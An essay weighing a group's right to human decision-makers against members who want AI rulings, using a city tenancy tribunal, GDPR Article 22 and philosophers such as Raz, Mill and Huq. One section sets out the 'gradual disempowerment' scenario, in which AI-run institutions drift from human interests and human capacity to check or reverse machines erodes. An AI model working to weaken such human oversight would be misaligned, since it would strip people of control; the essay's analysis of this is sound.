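# Collective Rights to Human Judgment and the People Who Prefer AI Decisions

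## The two claims and how they collide

A collective right to human judgment is a claim, held by a group rather than by any one member, to have humans make certain decisions affecting the group. These might include court rulings, exam grades, welfare decisions and medical treatment. The claim conflicts with the preferences of some members, who would rather have an artificial intelligence (AI) system decide their own cases. Most of the law on automated decisions deals with the opposite situation, in which someone wants a human to decide but gets a machine.

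Suppose a city tribunal hears 10,000 tenancy disputes a year. Human adjudicators decide all of them, and most residents want to keep it that way. A tenant whose landlord has kept her deposit asks for an AI ruling instead. She expects it to be faster and less biased than a human adjudicator, who might side with the landlord because of how she looks. Assume the landlord doesn't object, since otherwise the case would be about his rights rather than the residents' collective rights.

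The tenant is a dissenting member of the group. She is also what researchers call the decision subject, the person about whom somebody decides, as distinct from an official who uses an algorithm's advice. She is asking for an opt-out: an AI decision for herself where the group keeps human judgment. A rule that permitted this and set the conditions would be an exemption. (Many statutes use "opt-out" for the reverse choice, leaving the machine for a person. "Asking for a human" is a clearer name for that.)

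### The individual right to a human decision

The older and better-known claim is the right to a human decision, by which an individual can demand that a human make or review a decision about him or her. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) traces this right to a French data protection law of 1978. The law followed a scandal that began when a news report revealed SAFARI, a government plan to link the state's records on every citizen through a single identifier. The government's draft barred courts and public authorities from using automated processing as the sole basis for a decision that assessed human behaviour. Parliament extended the ban to private decisions and made it stricter for courts, which could not base such a decision even partly on an automated personality profile.

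The French legislators granted that human decisions could be fallible, but they feared that decisions would lose their "humane character" and worried about a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". The second worry concerns officials and institutions at least as much as the person whose case they decide. It remains even when a litigant is perfectly happy with her computer-made ruling. The right was therefore partly collective from the start, although the law that grew out of it mostly took an individual form.

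European lawmakers then spent a quarter of a century changing their position on whether people like the tenant could consent to automated decisions. The European Commission's first draft of a data protection directive, in 1990, followed the French model and allowed no exceptions. In 1992 the European Parliament proposed an exception for a person who had "requested or given his consent to" the automated assessment. The Commission rejected consent as a ground, and the Directive of 1995 made exceptions only for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. The Commission restored consent in its 2012 draft of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), now the European Union's data protection law. Under Article 22 of the final text, a person's explicit consent can lift the general rule against solely automated decisions.

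Similar rights have spread well beyond Europe. Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights*, finds versions in Chinese law, in the consumer laws of several American states and in an African Union convention that came into force in 2023. Their content varies a good deal. *The right to human decision*, a paper on the law and ethics of these proposals, distinguishes three forms:

- Contesting: an AI system decides, and the person affected can take the decision to a human reviewer.
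- Asking for a human: the person affected can have a human decide from the start.
- Exclusion: no machine may make decisions of a certain class, whoever is asking.

Only an exclusion binds someone who wants an AI decision, because it applies whatever they prefer. If the city instead gave residents a right to contest AI rulings or to ask for a human, the tenant could choose not to use it and accept the AI's ruling.

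One legal text can support more than one of these forms. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna (2022), in *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, report that Belgium wrote the 1995 Directive's rule into national law as a prohibition, while Sweden took it to require only a right that individuals could exercise. A Swede who preferred automated decisions therefore didn't need to do anything, while a Belgian with the same preference faced a ban unless an exception applied. The GDPR's wording did not settle the dispute, and De Cooman counts it among four controversies to reconsider after the EU court's ruling in SCHUFA, a case about credit scoring. The dispute matters less for the tenant than it might seem, because under either reading the GDPR allows automated decisions with explicit consent.

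True exclusions exist, but they are narrow. Lanna (2026), in *France*, notes that French law used to forbid automated administrative decisions and that the GDPR allowed national legislators to authorise them. The rule for courts lasted longer, and a National Assembly committee restated it in 2018 when it adopted the text Forteza (2018) proposed in *Amendement N° CL104*. That rule covers only court decisions that assess a person's behaviour and draw on automated processing meant to evaluate his or her personality. It might cover a ruling on whether a tenant had been a nuisance to her neighbours, but probably not a calculation of rent arrears. A collective right to human judgment over all 10,000 disputes would go much further than the French legislators did.

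It would also have to define a human decision. *The right to human decision* warns that hybrid procedures, in which an AI system recommends or drafts and a human has the final say, will make human and AI decisions even harder to distinguish. According to Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, European data protection authorities disregard human involvement when the person merely rubber-stamps the system's output without the authority or competence to change it. An adjudicator who signs AI drafts all day may therefore not give the residents the human judgment they wanted, and may still be too slow for the tenant.

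### What the tenant can claim

Without an exclusion, the tenant is free to accept an AI ruling if the tribunal offers one, but she is not entitled to one. The stronger claim, that the tribunal must offer it, also has defenders. Shany (2025), in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill*, argues that people may have good reasons to insist on AI systems that perform better than humans, and that they could base such demands on existing human rights, including the rights to health and to the benefits of scientific progress. He mentions quick access to compensation schemes as a possible part of an effective remedy, which is close to what someone waiting for a deposit wants.

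The two sides share some ideals. *Data Justice in Practice* (2022), a guide for developers, lists a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and a right to demand human review. It places both under the principle that people should determine "if, when, and how" AI systems are used. The tenant could also endorse that principle as written.

The argument from dignity is harder to apply to everyone. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* links bans on automated decisions to the idea that whoever decides a person's fate stands above that person, so a machine that decides may seem to rank above a human being. But the essay attributes the preference for human deciders to "some human beings", and says that some find a machine's decision insulting. Their objection is a good reason to let them ask for a human, but a much weaker reason to keep the machine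 away from a tenant who feels no insult. Anyone who still wants to exclude the machine needs an argument that does not depend on how she feels.

### Why one member cannot waive a collective right

The collective right to human judgment is meant to supply that argument. It differs from a general right to govern AI, such as the "Right to AI" that *Position* (2025) proposes, because it reserves some class of decisions for humans. Residents who held only the general right could vote for an AI tribunal.

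The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the most influential account of how a group can hold a right. In *The Nature of Rights*, a chapter of *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz (1988) says that someone has a right when an aspect of his or her well-being is, other things being equal, a sufficient reason for holding others to be under a duty. He sets three conditions for a collective right, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* quotes in full. First, an interest of human beings must justify the duty. Second, it must be their interest, as members of a group, in a public good, meaning one that is open to every member and that one member's use does not diminish for the rest. Third, no single member's interest in that good can be enough by itself to justify the duty.

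The encyclopedia's example is a city with dangerous traffic. One pedestrian's interest in safe walkways is not enough to oblige the authorities to build them, but the combined interest of all the pedestrians may be. If so, the pedestrians jointly hold a right that none of them holds individually.

In the tribunal case, the public good is the shared capacity to judge, which consists of the trained people, institutions, habits and past decisions that let a group decide for itself, check machines and take decisions back from them. Even residents who never use the tribunal have some interest in this capacity. Residents' combined interest might oblige the city to train and pay adjudicators, even though no single resident's interest would.

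The tenant therefore cannot waive the right. To waive a right is to release others from a duty they owe you. If your interest alone grounds the duty, your release normally ends it. But the tenant's interest was never enough to create the city's duty, so withdrawing it does not end the duty, which still rests on everyone else's interests. One tenant can neither give up the right nor weaken it, but the residents could give it up together. A large number of dissenters might also weaken it, since on Raz's account the number of people who share an interest affects the weight of their right.

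But the tenant's inability to waive the right proves less than defenders of the collective right need. It shows that the city must maintain a human tribunal, but it does not yet show that the tribunal must hear her case. Similarly, a pedestrian who prefers to walk in the traffic cannot cancel the city's duty to build walkways, but other people's right to walkways is no reason to make her use one. Raz's remark about education has the same limit. He holds that a right to education grounds a duty to provide each individual with educational opportunities "whether he wishes it or not", but providing an opportunity is different from making someone take it.

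To reach that conclusion, defenders must also show that human judgment, unlike a walkway, gets worse when people stop using it. If adjudicators stay competent only by adjudicating, each person who chooses an AI decision instead slightly weakens the human judgment that the others share. Whether this happens, and by how much, is partly an empirical question, and much of the dispute depends on the answer.

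Some sympathetic theorists would hesitate even if they granted the premise. Denise Réaume developed a theory of group rights to goods that people can only enjoy together, such as a shared language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she directs those rights against outsiders and thinks coercing reluctant insiders would ask too much of them. Will Kymlicka, a liberal defender of minority cultures, is also reluctant to let groups turn their rights on their own members. However, clubs, churches and political parties bind their members all the time, and democracies routinely make collective decisions that bind individuals. The worry is strongest for groups that people cannot easily leave. The tenant could resign from a tennis club over its rules, but could not reasonably be expected to move to another city over a deposit.

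*Group rights and shared interests* challenges the whole account. It contends that interests can ground a group right only if the group has an irreducible interest of its own, which makes the group a moral entity separate from its members. If that is correct, defenders of the tribunal would have to appeal to the interest of the city as such. Dissenters should not welcome this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics fear individual wills would not count at all on matters that belong to a group with its own moral standing. Raz's version at least includes the tenant among the people whose interests justify the right, so she can ask what the right does for her.

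### Where the positions part

Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice, without consent, for that person's own good. If the tribunal refused the tenant because the machine might treat her badly, that would be paternalism. Refusing her for the sake of the other residents does not seem paternalistic, although the two motives are easy to mix.

Two tendencies described in psychology affect how seriously to take either side's preference. Algorithm aversion is preferring human judgment to an algorithm's even where the algorithm does as well or better. Algorithm appreciation is giving a judgment more weight when it comes from an algorithm than when the same judgment comes from a person. Aversion might explain why the residents want human adjudicators, and appreciation why the tenant does not, so either side can use psychology to question the other's preference. Lobel (2024), in *Automation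 Rights*, wants lawmakers to temper both aversion and what she calls "algorithmic adoration". Appreciation need not be a mistake, since the algorithm sometimes deserves the extra weight.

Defenders of a binding collective right argue that the tribunal should refuse the tenant's request for an AI ruling, because the capacity to judge belongs to the residents jointly and each of them must help sustain it. Defenders of individual choice argue that she may have one, because the case is hers and the residents' wish for human judges gives them no authority over it. Defenders of a collective right with exemptions argue that the city must preserve human judgment but should exempt her on terms that keep the shared capacity intact.

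They disagree on these questions:

- Does the city override the tenant for her own good or for the sake of everyone else, and does the difference justify the override?
- What do people choose when they can pick between human and algorithmic deciders, and what changes their minds?
- Which preferences should count against the collective right, if some rest on false beliefs about the machine and others on bitter experience of human adjudicators?
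- How many of the 10,000 disputes can leave before the adjudicators lose the ability to judge well or to check the machine?
- What does the law already allow someone in the tenant's position to have?
- Could the city write an exemption that gives her the AI ruling and still keeps enough human judgment for everyone else?

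## The case for a collective right that binds every member

The city may owe its residents a human tribunal whatever the tenant prefers. Defenders of a binding right usually want more than that. They might ask her only to accept that human judges exist, ask her to help pay for them whether or not she uses them, or insist that she bring her own case before one. Three arguments support these demands to different degrees.

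### Judging one another as a shared practice

Denise Réaume's theory of group rights concerns what she calls participatory goods. *Rights and Participatory Goods* (Morauta, 2005) sets out the standard definition, on which a participatory good consists in an activity that needs more than one participant. The conviviality of a party is an example. It consists in the guests' talking and laughing together, rather than in something they produce first and enjoy afterwards, so no guest can have it alone. Clean air is a public good because everyone in town can breathe it, but it is not participatory, because each person breathes alone and the air would be just as good for one resident if nobody else enjoyed it.

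Defenders can say the same of judging one another. When a landlord has to explain to another resident why he kept a deposit, and that resident has to give him and the tenant reasons for the ruling, the three are also holding one another to rules they all live under. A machine might produce the rulings just as well, but this shared activity exists only while people do it. The Institute for Ethics in AI's essay comes close to the idea when it suggests that a human decision can reaffirm a person's social status as a human being. It adds that being treated by a human in important matters may be near the core of belonging to a human society, "at least at the present transitional phase", while dealing with machines is still the exception.

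If this is right, the tenant affects the people who stay when she opts out of human judgment. Her choice is less like buying an air purifier, which makes her neighbours' air no worse, than like leaving a party, which changes the party a little for the other guests. Once AI decides some residents' cases, human judgment becomes one service among several rather than something all residents do together. A landlord might reasonably ask why he should explain himself to a neighbour when the landlord next door doesn't have to.

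The tenant may answer that the practice is worth nothing to her. Defenders can reply with an argument from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whose 1987 paper *Can communal goods be human rights?* responded to talk of a new generation of human rights concerning peace, the environment and economic development. Marmor (2001) reports in *Do We Have a Right to Common Goods?* that Waldron held that communal goods have their worth for the members of a group considered together, and concluded that individuals cannot have rights to them. If so, asking residents one at a time what they get out of human judgment is the wrong way to measure its worth.

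Marmor thinks Waldron goes too far, because a party's conviviality is good for the guests and not for the party, and a guest can have a strong interest of her own in something she cannot enjoy alone. Marmor seems right, and defenders of the collective right can agree with little loss to their argument. It requires the practice to depend on many people, but not to have value apart from its value to them.

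It is harder to show that the tenant must take part, and defenders have to go further than Réaume did. She thought coercing reluctant members was too burdensome, and she also doubted that willing participation could be a duty at all, since enforcing it would mean "the compulsion of that which cannot be compelled". People who are ordered to be friends, for example, don't have much of a friendship. Similarly, if the value of human judgment lies in the residents' willingness to submit to one another's judgment, summoning a reluctant tenant produces no more of that willingness.

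Morauta offers an example that supports the defenders. Stephen plays the trumpet in a jazz trio. He is tired after weeks of work, would have to borrow an instrument, and would stay at home if he had no obligations to the other players and his record label. He plays anyway, and the trio improvises as well as ever. The joint improvisation is a participatory good, even though Stephen took part only because he had to. Morauta concludes that people can sometimes have what he calls an actualization right, a right that a joint activity take place and therefore that others join in. Whether they have one depends on how strong the interests are, how many people the duties burden, and how heavily. He doubts, for instance, that anyone has a right that others speak his or her native language.

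Courts look more like the jazz trio than like a friendship. Defendants, witnesses and jurors often don't want to be there, and nobody thinks a trial stops being human judgment because the defendant came under protest. But the tenant differs from Stephen because she merely lives in the city, while he had obligations to particular people, presumably because he had taken them on. The trio also cannot play without its trumpeter, but the tribunal would still have 9,999 other disputes to hear without the tenant's.

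Marmor objects to such duties on moral grounds. People can enjoy a common good only if enough of them share the values that make it good, so a right to one would typically require others to share those values. He thinks a liberal society should leave people free to decide what they value, so he denies that a minority culture has a right against its own members that they keep it flourishing. But he accepts that someone can have a duty to do something valuable without seeing its value. A summons requires the tenant only to attend the hearing, and she can do that while believing a machine would do better. Marmor's objection therefore doesn't rule out making her attend, but defenders still have to explain what her attendance adds when she thinks the hearing is pointless.

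Marmor gives the city more support on how it spends money. He allows that a group may use its common resources to sustain its culture, and that this right may hold against its own members. He also prefers subsidies to direct social or legal pressure. For example, he thinks an ethnic minority that wants its members to follow a dress code does better to tie the code to subsidised education or recreation. The city could likewise spend the tenant's taxes on human adjudicators and make their hearings free.

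The appeal to a shared practice is therefore a good argument that she must help pay. It supports making her appear only if a hearing with an unwilling tenant still has the value the residents care about, and enough of it to justify what she gives up.

### Keeping the means to check and reverse machines

A defender who cares little about the experience of appearing before a neighbour can argue instead from what the city stands to lose. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might lose influence over their institutions a little at a time, without any machine seizing power.

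Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests tolerably well. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. A less visible reason is that these systems cannot run without people. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have to educate them and keep their cooperation. As AI systems take over this work, institutions depend less on people and have less reason to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive because they need little tax from their citizens. They also argue that the problem spreads from one system to another, since companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence the laws that might have protected those people.

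Human judges matter because officials apply the law with discretion and can question an order or refuse to carry it out. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if AI systems drafted and interpreted law, the law might become too complex for people to deal with directly, and human review of AI decisions might depend on more AI. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop developing a skill because they expect machines to take over the task, making the takeover more likely. For example, a law graduate who expects AI to decide tenancy disputes has little reason to train as an adjudicator.

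This argument is attractive because it could hold even if the tenant is right about nearly everything she believes about the AI. Suppose the AI would give her, and everyone else who asked, a faster and fairer ruling than any human adjudicator. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can drift away from human interests even while each AI system does exactly what its specification requires. The residents might find nothing wrong with any single ruling and still end up with nobody who could tell when the rulings had gone bad, or take over if they had.

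The tenant can't easily say this doesn't concern her. Once a machine has ruled on her deposit, her need for people who can check the machine is at least as great as her neighbours'. Those people learn their trade by working on cases like hers, so if she withholds her case, she benefits from a safeguard that others maintain.

Kulveit and colleagues argue, from history and from incentives, that institutions respond to people partly because they need them, and that competition will push institutions to need people less. The argument is conceptual, with historical illustrations, and includes no measurements of what happened to judges after a court handed cases to AI. Their claims about the law are worded as conjectures. They call it "conceivable" that AI could one day make judicial decisions, and they say that human review might fail. Concluding from this that humans would permanently lose influence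 requires a much larger inference, and concluding that humans would go extinct, which they consider a plausible result, requires a larger one still.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled before machines could handle difficult disputes, the city would still need human judges, and the danger to them would shrink.

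Kulveit and colleagues list it as an open research question where the tipping points lie beyond which human influence is "critically compromised". The tenant would object that the city therefore can't tell from their argument whether the tribunal is in danger after ten departures or after nine thousand. Kulveit and colleagues also expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because people try harder to get around a restriction the more value it sacrifices. A rule that denied thousands of tenants a ruling they thought better would invite such efforts.

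Their proposals include mandatory human oversight for critical decisions, which could bind the tenant, though a dispute over a deposit may not count as critical. They also include a tax on AI revenues to subsidise human participation in key sectors, which would preserve human judges without forcing anyone to use them. Bhorat (2023), in *Automation Anxiety And a Right to Freedom from Automated Systems and AI*, defends a right of individuals and communities to keep abilities such as making their own decisions, and warns that pilots and clinicians can lose core skills to automation. But he proposes giving people alternatives to automated systems and leverage against them, and neither requires closing those systems to people who want them.

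The danger of losing control is therefore a strong reason for the city to keep human judges with enough practice to recognise a bad ruling and enough authority to reverse it. It is also a reason for the tenant to help pay for them. But it justifies requiring a human to decide her own case only if her money cannot make up for withholding that case. That may be true if judges need cases to stay competent, but her dispute is only 0.01 per cent of a year's practice. Defenders of a binding right must therefore argue that the city cannot exempt her without exempting everyone else who asks, and that enough people would ask to weaken the judges' skills.

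### Decisions made in everyone's name

When the tribunal orders a landlord to return a deposit, it uses the city's authority rather than selling a service to two customers, and officials may seize his money if he refuses. The adjudicator acts in the residents' name, and they bear some responsibility if the order is unjust. Defenders infer that the residents as a whole, and not just the two parties, may decide how the tribunal reaches its rulings. French legislators had a related concern in 1978, when they worried about a flight from responsibility.

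If a landlord and a tenant agree to settle their dispute by tossing a coin, nobody should stop them from doing it at home. But it would be odd if they could require an adjudicator to toss the coin and issue the result as a ruling of the tribunal, even though both consent and nobody else loses money. Their consent settles what they may do with their own money, but not what a public body may do on behalf of everyone else. The example shows only that the parties' agreement is not enough, since an AI ruling may be far better than a coin toss, and better than an adjudicator's ruling too.

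Marmor gives this argument some theoretical support, although he is writing about democracy in general, not tribunals. He suggests that political power is probably a common good, since nobody can enjoy it alone. He does not think people have a right to political power as such, but he thinks they may have a right to a fair share of it once it exists, and he sees democracy as a commitment to equal shares.

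The power to order landlords to pay is political power. If Marmor is right, the tenant has an equal share in deciding how the city uses it. That share entitles her to vote and campaign for an AI tribunal, but not to create one for herself. If the council adopted its rule without hearing people like her, she could also complain that it had denied her an equal share in the decision.

This argument most directly supports the demand that she appear before a human. If she wants a ruling from the city, she must accept it in the form the city uses. Defenders can object before adjudicators lose their skills, because even a single AI ruling would be issued in the residents' name.

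But the argument covers only what public bodies do. If the tenant and her landlord hire a private AI arbitrator and both comply with the result, nobody has acted for the residents. If she asks the city to enforce the result, the city would be acting for them, and they could reasonably set conditions for enforcement. The argument also fits court rulings and welfare decisions much better than medical treatment, because a doctor who reads a scan does not act for the patient's fellow citizens.

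Authority over the procedure also doesn't favour humans by itself, since the residents could use it to choose machines. To derive a right to human judgment from that authority, defenders must add that only a human can properly speak for the residents. They might say that whoever acts in other people's name must be answerable to them, and that a human adjudicator can explain herself in public, feel ashamed of a bad ruling and lose her job over it. One reply is that an official could adopt the AI's ruling as his own and answer for it. But he would have to understand the ruling well enough to reject it, so the city would still need someone who could judge.

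Defenders have the strongest case when they combine this argument with the one about checking machines. The residents' authority over their own tribunal explains why they may set terms for the tenant at all, and the danger of losing competent judges gives them a reason to exclude AI decisions. Together these make it legitimate for the residents to require a human hearing. But if each resident had a right to the tenant's attendance, the residents would presumably wrong one another by voting to let her have an AI ruling, and the combined argument does not show that they would.

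### Whether a group can hold such a right

All these arguments concern what the city owes its residents collectively. Jan Narveson, a philosopher sceptical of group rights, would ask who holds that claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that only individuals make decisions and "can literally have values". If he is right, the city has no interest in human judgment beyond the interests of its residents.

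James Griffin, another critic, examines supposed group rights case by case. According to the encyclopedia, he argues that many turn out not to be rights at all, or to reduce to the rights of individuals. The second possibility is alarming for defenders, because if the collective right to human judgment were just a bundle of individual rights to a human decision, the tenant could waive hers and opt out.

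The usual reply to Narveson is that the right does not require a group mind. His objection applies to what the encyclopedia calls the corporate conception of group rights, on which the group holds the right as a single entity. On Raz's account, the right rests on the combined interests of individual people. For example, a linguistic minority may claim public services in its own language because its speakers want them, and the number of speakers matters because such services are expensive.

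The reply also works for participatory goods. Residents can enjoy a shared practice of judging only with others, but the people who enjoy it are still individual residents, like the guests at Marmor's party.

Griffin's challenge is harder to dismiss, but defenders of the collective right may be able to accept it and still keep much of what they wanted. Even if the collective right reduces to individual rights, these need not be rights to a human decision in one's own case. Morauta argues that an individual's right can rest partly on other people's interests. A parent who cares for a severely disabled child has a right to financial support from the government, and the child's interest is part of the reason, perhaps an indispensable part. Similarly, each resident might have an individual right that the city keep human judges, justified partly by what those judges do for everyone else. The tenant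 could give up her own right, but her neighbours' rights would still require the city to keep the judges.

Some may prefer the corporate conception anyway, since a city is more organised than a crowd. *Group rights and shared interests* doubts that groups have the kind of agency needed to hold rights. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit think that organised groups such as states and churches have this agency, because such groups can form beliefs and aims and act on them with reasonable consistency. A city with a council and a charter would seem to qualify.

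But this would not let the city treat the tenant however it likes. The encyclopedia reports that List and Pettit would grant groups only those rights that benefit individual people, and fewer rights than individuals have, because groups are so much more powerful. Dwight Newman thinks groups have interests of their own, but he still holds that a group's claims on its members are legitimate only if they serve the members' interests. The tenant could ask the city to show that compulsory human hearings meet this condition.

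Waldron (2002), in *Taking Group Rights Carefully*, takes it as settled that group rights are logically possible and examines the practical consequences of recognising them. The encyclopedia describes a common fear among critics that group rights strengthen whoever already runs the group. In the tribunal's case, they might include adjudicators and lawyers, who make a living from human hearings and can speak for "the residents" more easily than a tenant waiting for her deposit can.

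Other critics, including Réaume, object to adding interests together at all, since rights are supposed to protect individuals when they are outnumbered. Defenders who answer Narveson by adding up interests face this objection. They must also count the tenant's interest in a quick ruling from a decider she trusts, along with the interests of everyone who agrees with her.

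## The case for letting individuals choose an AI decision

If the city adds up its residents' interests, the tenant starts at a disadvantage because most residents want human judges. Her defenders therefore tend to begin by arguing that there is a limit to what any majority may require of one person.

### A limit on what the majority may compel

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known statement of that limit in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may use force or the pressure of opinion against a person only to prevent harm to others. Her own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". Others may argue and plead with her but not compel her.

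Under Mill's principle, the residents may warn the tenant that an AI ruling would be bad for her, but they may not refuse her one for that reason, or because they would hate to be judged by a machine themselves. Mill held that an opinion about how others should behave is only a preference if no reasons support it, and that when other people share it, it is "still only many people's liking instead of one".

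Mill also had an answer to defenders of a binding right who say that the residents are governing themselves. In a democracy the people who exercise power are not always those over whom they exercise it, so "self-government" means the government of each person by all the rest. The tenant can vote on how the tribunal works, but if she belongs to a permanent minority, her vote may never change anything. Mill recalled that religious minorities had to ask for permission to differ once they saw that they could not become majorities, and the tenant is asking for something similar.

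But the principle limits compulsion, and it isn't obvious that the city compels her. The city would be compelling her if it forbade her and her landlord to take their dispute to a private AI arbitrator, but if it only declines to run an AI tribunal, it is withholding a service, much like declining to build a swimming pool. Her defenders can reply that only the city can send officials to recover her deposit, so it owes her reasonable terms for their help. That seems right, but reasonable terms could still include a human hearing.

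Mill also thought that people could owe each other more than not doing harm. For example, society could compel someone to testify in court or to do a fair share of the joint work on which it depends. Defenders of a binding right could say that bringing one's disputes to a human adjudicator is joint work of this kind. But a court often needs a particular witness, while the tribunal could easily do without one deposit dispute. Mill also thought that workers who all want shorter hours may need a law to get them, but this doesn't settle the matter either, because the tenant doesn't want what the other residents want.

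Many decisions also involve a second party who did not choose the AI. Mill held that people should be free where their conduct need not affect others "unless they like", provided everyone involved is an adult of ordinary understanding. The tenant's choice fits this rule because her landlord has agreed to it. If he wanted a human adjudicator, it would not fit. No procedure could then give both of them what they want, and her liberty would give her no authority over his case.

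Requiring both sides to agree to an AI decision, though the natural solution, can favour one of them. A company that lets out hundreds of flats can learn how the AI tends to rule and agree only when it is likely to win, whereas a tenant may have only one case in her life. The company could also refuse an AI decision just to make her wait for a hearing.

Sometimes the second party is harder to identify. If a school lets a machine grade one pupil's exam while teachers grade the rest, the other pupils may be competing with that pupil for the same university places, and nobody asked for their consent. A defendant who wants an algorithm to decide on bail affects anyone he might hurt if it wrongly releases him. A patient who wants an AI system to read her scan affects hardly anyone else. The argument from liberty is therefore strongest in medicine, and nearly as strong for a decision about a deposit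 when the landlord agrees to use AI.

### Protecting the group and restricting its members

Kymlicka's distinction between external protections and internal restrictions helps the tenant. A group claims external protections against the larger society, to keep outsiders' decisions from undermining it, and internal restrictions against its own members, to keep their dissent from doing so. Kymlicka thinks liberals can accept many external protections but should reject internal restrictions.

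A city's ban on AI decisions can protect its residents from outsiders or restrict them, depending on whom the city uses it against. Suppose the national government wanted to save money by replacing the tribunal with software, and the city refused. The ban would then protect something the residents valued. But when the city uses the same ban to turn down the tenant, it restricts one of its own members.

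Defenders of the ban might object that an outside company unable to sell its software to the tribunal could instead sign up residents one at a time, until few of them still used human adjudicators. The city could prevent this only by limiting what residents may sign. This is a problem for Kymlicka's distinction, but the ban still wouldn't be a purely external protection, because it would work by restricting people like the tenant.

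The defenders' better reply is that the restriction is mild. Kymlicka uses the term "internal restriction" only for limits on members' basic civil and political liberties, and he does not count taxes or jury service. A compulsory hearing about a deposit looks more like jury service than like punishment for heresy, and it leaves the tenant's political liberties intact. A rule that stopped her from following an AI system's medical advice would be much more serious, because it would govern what happens to her body. Kymlicka's distinction is therefore a reason to suspect the ban when the city applies it to her, but it may not be enough to condemn the ban in a deposit case.

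### Whether a human decision is worth insisting on

These arguments would protect the tenant's choice even if the AI were mediocre. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asks instead whether a human decision is valuable enough for anyone to have a right to it. He considers machine-learning tools that governments use to distribute benefits or coerce people, as in welfare and bail, and finds no general justification for the right.

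Huq first asks what a right to a human decision would require. People choose a tool's design and training data, so no decision comes from a machine alone. The right must therefore be a narrower one, to have a person step in after the machine has classified someone. He also doubts that machines are more opaque than people, since nobody can see into a judge's mind.

He then examines four possible grounds for the right.

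The first reason to allow the choice is accuracy. American courts promise a process that keeps the risk of error acceptably low, not a correct result in every case. Huq argues that machines often make fewer mistakes than people on tasks that both can perform. He cites an estimate that machine-led decisions could cut repeat offending among people released after arraignment for domestic violence from 20 to 10 per cent, although he acknowledges that critics doubt whether anyone can predict individual violence.

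The second ground is people's interest in taking part in their own cases. Huq argues that a human hearing can harm a person's dignity, although it is usually defended as a way of respecting it. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger may air your faults in public, rank you in a hurry and decide against you out of dislike. Many people might find an impersonal machine less humiliating. The tenant, who worries about how an adjudicator will see her, could make the same argument.

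People also want to give reasons and correct mistakes, which is a harder case for Huq. An automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, who then lost her chance of federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Her experience seems to support a right to human review for everyone in her position.

Huq thinks letting people appeal to a human reviewer would probably produce more errors overall. Reviewers reverse correct decisions as well as wrong ones, and the people who appeal may be those with the most money or education rather than the best cases. He points to US federal sentencing, where judges had to follow guidelines that worked like a very simple algorithm until the Supreme Court gave them more discretion in 2005. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some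 jurisdictions. Studies of probation officers also found that risk predictions became less accurate when officers overrode the scores. Huq thinks Taylor deserved a better system, and that correcting cases one at a time may delay it.

This evidence is relevant to the tenant, but most of it is about predicting reoffending. An adjudicator who reads a lease and looks at photographs of a carpet is doing a different job, and might do it better than a probation officer predicts reoffending.

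The third ground is that the state should have reasons for its decisions and should treat the people it decides about as individuals. Huq observes that officials often give no reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal, and that designers build the reasons for a machine's decisions into it beforehand. But he accepts part of the complaint about individual treatment. Statistics about a population may be a fair basis for predicting what someone will do, but they are a poor basis for holding someone responsible for what has already happened, at least if the state wants to deter such conduct.

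This concession matters much in tenancy disputes, which are largely about past events. Suppose an AI system ruled against the tenant because most tenants with dogs ruin their carpets. She would have had no reason to look after hers, since she would have lost either way. A system that examined photographs of her own carpet would avoid the problem, and Huq points out that machines aren't limited to population-wide evidence. The tenant should therefore want to know what evidence the system uses before she asks for an AI decision.

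The fourth ground is the effect of machine decisions on society. They might let the state coerce people more cheaply, encourage officials to trust software too readily, add to the power of governments and large companies, or stop the law from developing through new cases. Huq takes these dangers seriously but thinks an individual right is a poor defence against them, because it works only when scattered and often vulnerable people choose to use it. He prefers measures such as regular audits.

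On this last ground, Huq's argument supports the tenant less than it first seems to. He objects that *individuals* cannot be relied on to protect everyone else by exercising their rights. A collective right to human judgment would not rely on them, because it would apply whether or not they wanted a human. He even allows that human decisions may sometimes be a useful "instrument of institutional design". Someone who fears gradual disempowerment could accept nearly everything he says about accuracy and dignity and still want the city to keep human judges, though they could no longer assume that a human hearing benefits the tenant herself.

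Huq also might not let a machine decide the tenant's case. He limits machine decisions to high-volume matters with enough past data to support good predictions, and he excludes decisions that involve moral judgment and many questions that courts now settle at civil trials. Ten thousand disputes a year is a high volume, but an adjudicator may have to decide whether a landlord behaved reasonably, which is partly a moral question.

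Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court, instead of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual standards of performance. It must also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves the details for later work. This right would protect the tenant from a bad AI ruling, but it would not oblige the city to offer her an AI ruling.

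### From better decisions to a choice of decider

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese comes closer to saying that the city should offer one. In *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), an essay for The Regulatory Review, he endorses Huq's conclusions and argues that if machines do better in the ways that matter, there is at least an initial case against any right to a worse human decision. He expects that people may eventually stop calling for a right to human decisions and, in some areas, start calling for a right to machine decisions.

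Insisting on human judgment can leave people worse off, as an episode that Huq mentions shows. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes. Under pressure from the community, it returned to human decisions, which had a far lower success rate. A household with a defective pipe could have waited longer for a new one because other people preferred human judgment.

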